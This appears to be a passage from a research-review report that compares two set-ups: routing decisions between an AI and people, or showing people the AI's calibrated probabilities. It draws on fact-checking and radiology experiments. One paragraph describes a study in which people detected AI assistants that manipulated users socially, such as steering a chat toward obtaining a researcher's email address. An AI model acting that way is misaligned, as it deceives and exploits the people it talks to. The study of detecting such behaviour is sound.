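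Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared routing with informing people in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they learned the correct answer after each statement. The AI, based on GPT-4o, gave a calibrated probability that the statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw this probability for every statement. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they clearly knew or found information that the AI lacked. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. The researchers therefore designed a router that assigns those statements to the AI and the others to people. They tested the router and other policies on new participants.

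| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No AI assessment of the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 74.9% |

Routing with the AI's probability shown was 2.6 points more accurate than showing people the probability and letting them decide everything. With routing, showing the probability added only 0.2 points, which wasn't significant, probably because the AI was unsure about all the statements people still had to judge. A statistical rule that combined participants' own probabilities with the AI's reached 75.3%, so routing achieved most of the attainable gain.

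Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort did only modest harm. Participants did more harm by giving too much weight to their own findings. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their slight tendency to give the AI's probability too little weight.

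These participants apparently needed to learn more about their own reliability than about the AI's. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident. The same display could therefore correct the main mistake of one group but not the other.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much smaller gains from routing. They combined the answers of about 420 online participants with those of GPT-5-mini, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, the majority of participants on 49.9%, and the best router on 69.3%. The study was far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. The participants were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so the router achieved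 less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so routing by confidence couldn't work there. Routing by type of threat looked more promising. In one set of conversations, people caught assistants that manipulated users socially, for example by steering a chat towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. The researchers found this difference in a small number of conversations.

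Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Individual accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. When the AI's main answer was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, which the researchers see as over-reliance. But on those questions, participants were right 25% of the time with the suggestions and 19% without them. Most would have been wrong without the suggestions too, so rejecting the AI's answer wouldn't have been enough to get the question right. The display also didn't include the AI's confidence, so this didn't test the effect of telling people that an answer was doubtful.

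### Errors that a router inherits

A router uses the same reliability estimates as a display, but no one weighs them before it acts, so wrong estimates lead directly to wrong decisions. Suppose the hospital lets the fracture AI decide the 600 scans with a score of 90% or more, on which it is right 95% of the time. The doctor decides the other 400 alone and is right on 85%, so overall accuracy is 91%. A new scanner then lowers the AI's accuracy on high-scoring scans to 80% without changing the scores. Overall accuracy falls to 82%, lower than the doctor would achieve without any AI. A doctor who still read every scan might notice the change, but no doctor sees those 600 scans.

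The router designed by Agarwal and colleagues relies on calibrated probabilities. They point out that an organisation can recalibrate its AI using a sample of cases with true answers, and can repeat this as the data slowly change. A hospital that automates its high-scoring scans would therefore still need to send a random sample of them to a doctor to get the true answers.

A router can also send unfamiliar cases to people, as Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) propose in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. They explain that a router can't easily predict how badly an AI will do on unfamiliar data, because the router's own training data contain few such cases. They use a detector that works much like a case flag and makes the same kinds of mistake.

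Routing also changes what operators need to know. In the fracture example, the AI is right on 89% of all scans but only 80% of those with a score below 90%. A doctor who receives only the low-scoring scans and sees the 89% figure would wrongly defer to the AI. The display should show 80%, which is below the doctor's own 85%.

Some organisations can't use a router because a person must make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probability still improved results by more than 3 points over showing them no assessment. Showing one of three levels worked about as well as showing the exact probability, so a simple display may be enough.

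### From online volunteers to trained operators

Most of this evidence comes from people who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. Trained operators usually have better answers of their own. The laypeople in the study by Xu and colleagues got only 44% of the graduate-level science questions right, so they had little knowledge to rely on when the AI was wrong. A specialist who saw the same doubtful answers could gain more from reliability information. But a specialist may also gain less from a warning if they can already see the problem, as when a radiologist sees that an image is blurred.

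The meta-analysis found the same average loss, −0.23, for experts and non-experts. But the plausible range for experts runs from −0.51 to 0.04, so the two groups could still differ considerably. The chest X-ray experiment can't settle whether they differ, because it gave physicians no information about how reliable the advice was. Operators who use a system for months may learn what its signals mean, or they may stop reading them. Single-session experiments can't show which is more likely.

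The AI in these experiments is often weaker than current models. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. They assumed people would respond to a given probability as before. If people saw the AI's probability and made every decision, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's own. Routing would reach 86.7%. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and people would be only slightly more accurate than the AI on most of those.

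The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

It is also harder for a warning to justify overruling a more accurate AI. Suppose a future fracture AI is right on 99% of scans and the doctor is still right on 85%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right about 17 times as often as the doctor. A warning should therefore change the decision only if it is more than about 17 times as common on the AI's wrong answers as on its right ones. For the current AI, which is right on 89% of scans, a ratio of about 1.4 is enough. The case flag in the earlier example with 10,000 scans had a ratio of about 1.8, so a flag of that quality could justify overruling the current AI but not the more accurate one.

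Average accuracy isn't always the right test of whether a person should stay involved. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and that many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. If a doctor introduces ten minor errors for every life-threatening one they catch, average accuracy falls. Keeping the doctor involved is still better if the life-threatening error would have done more harm than the ten minor ones combined.
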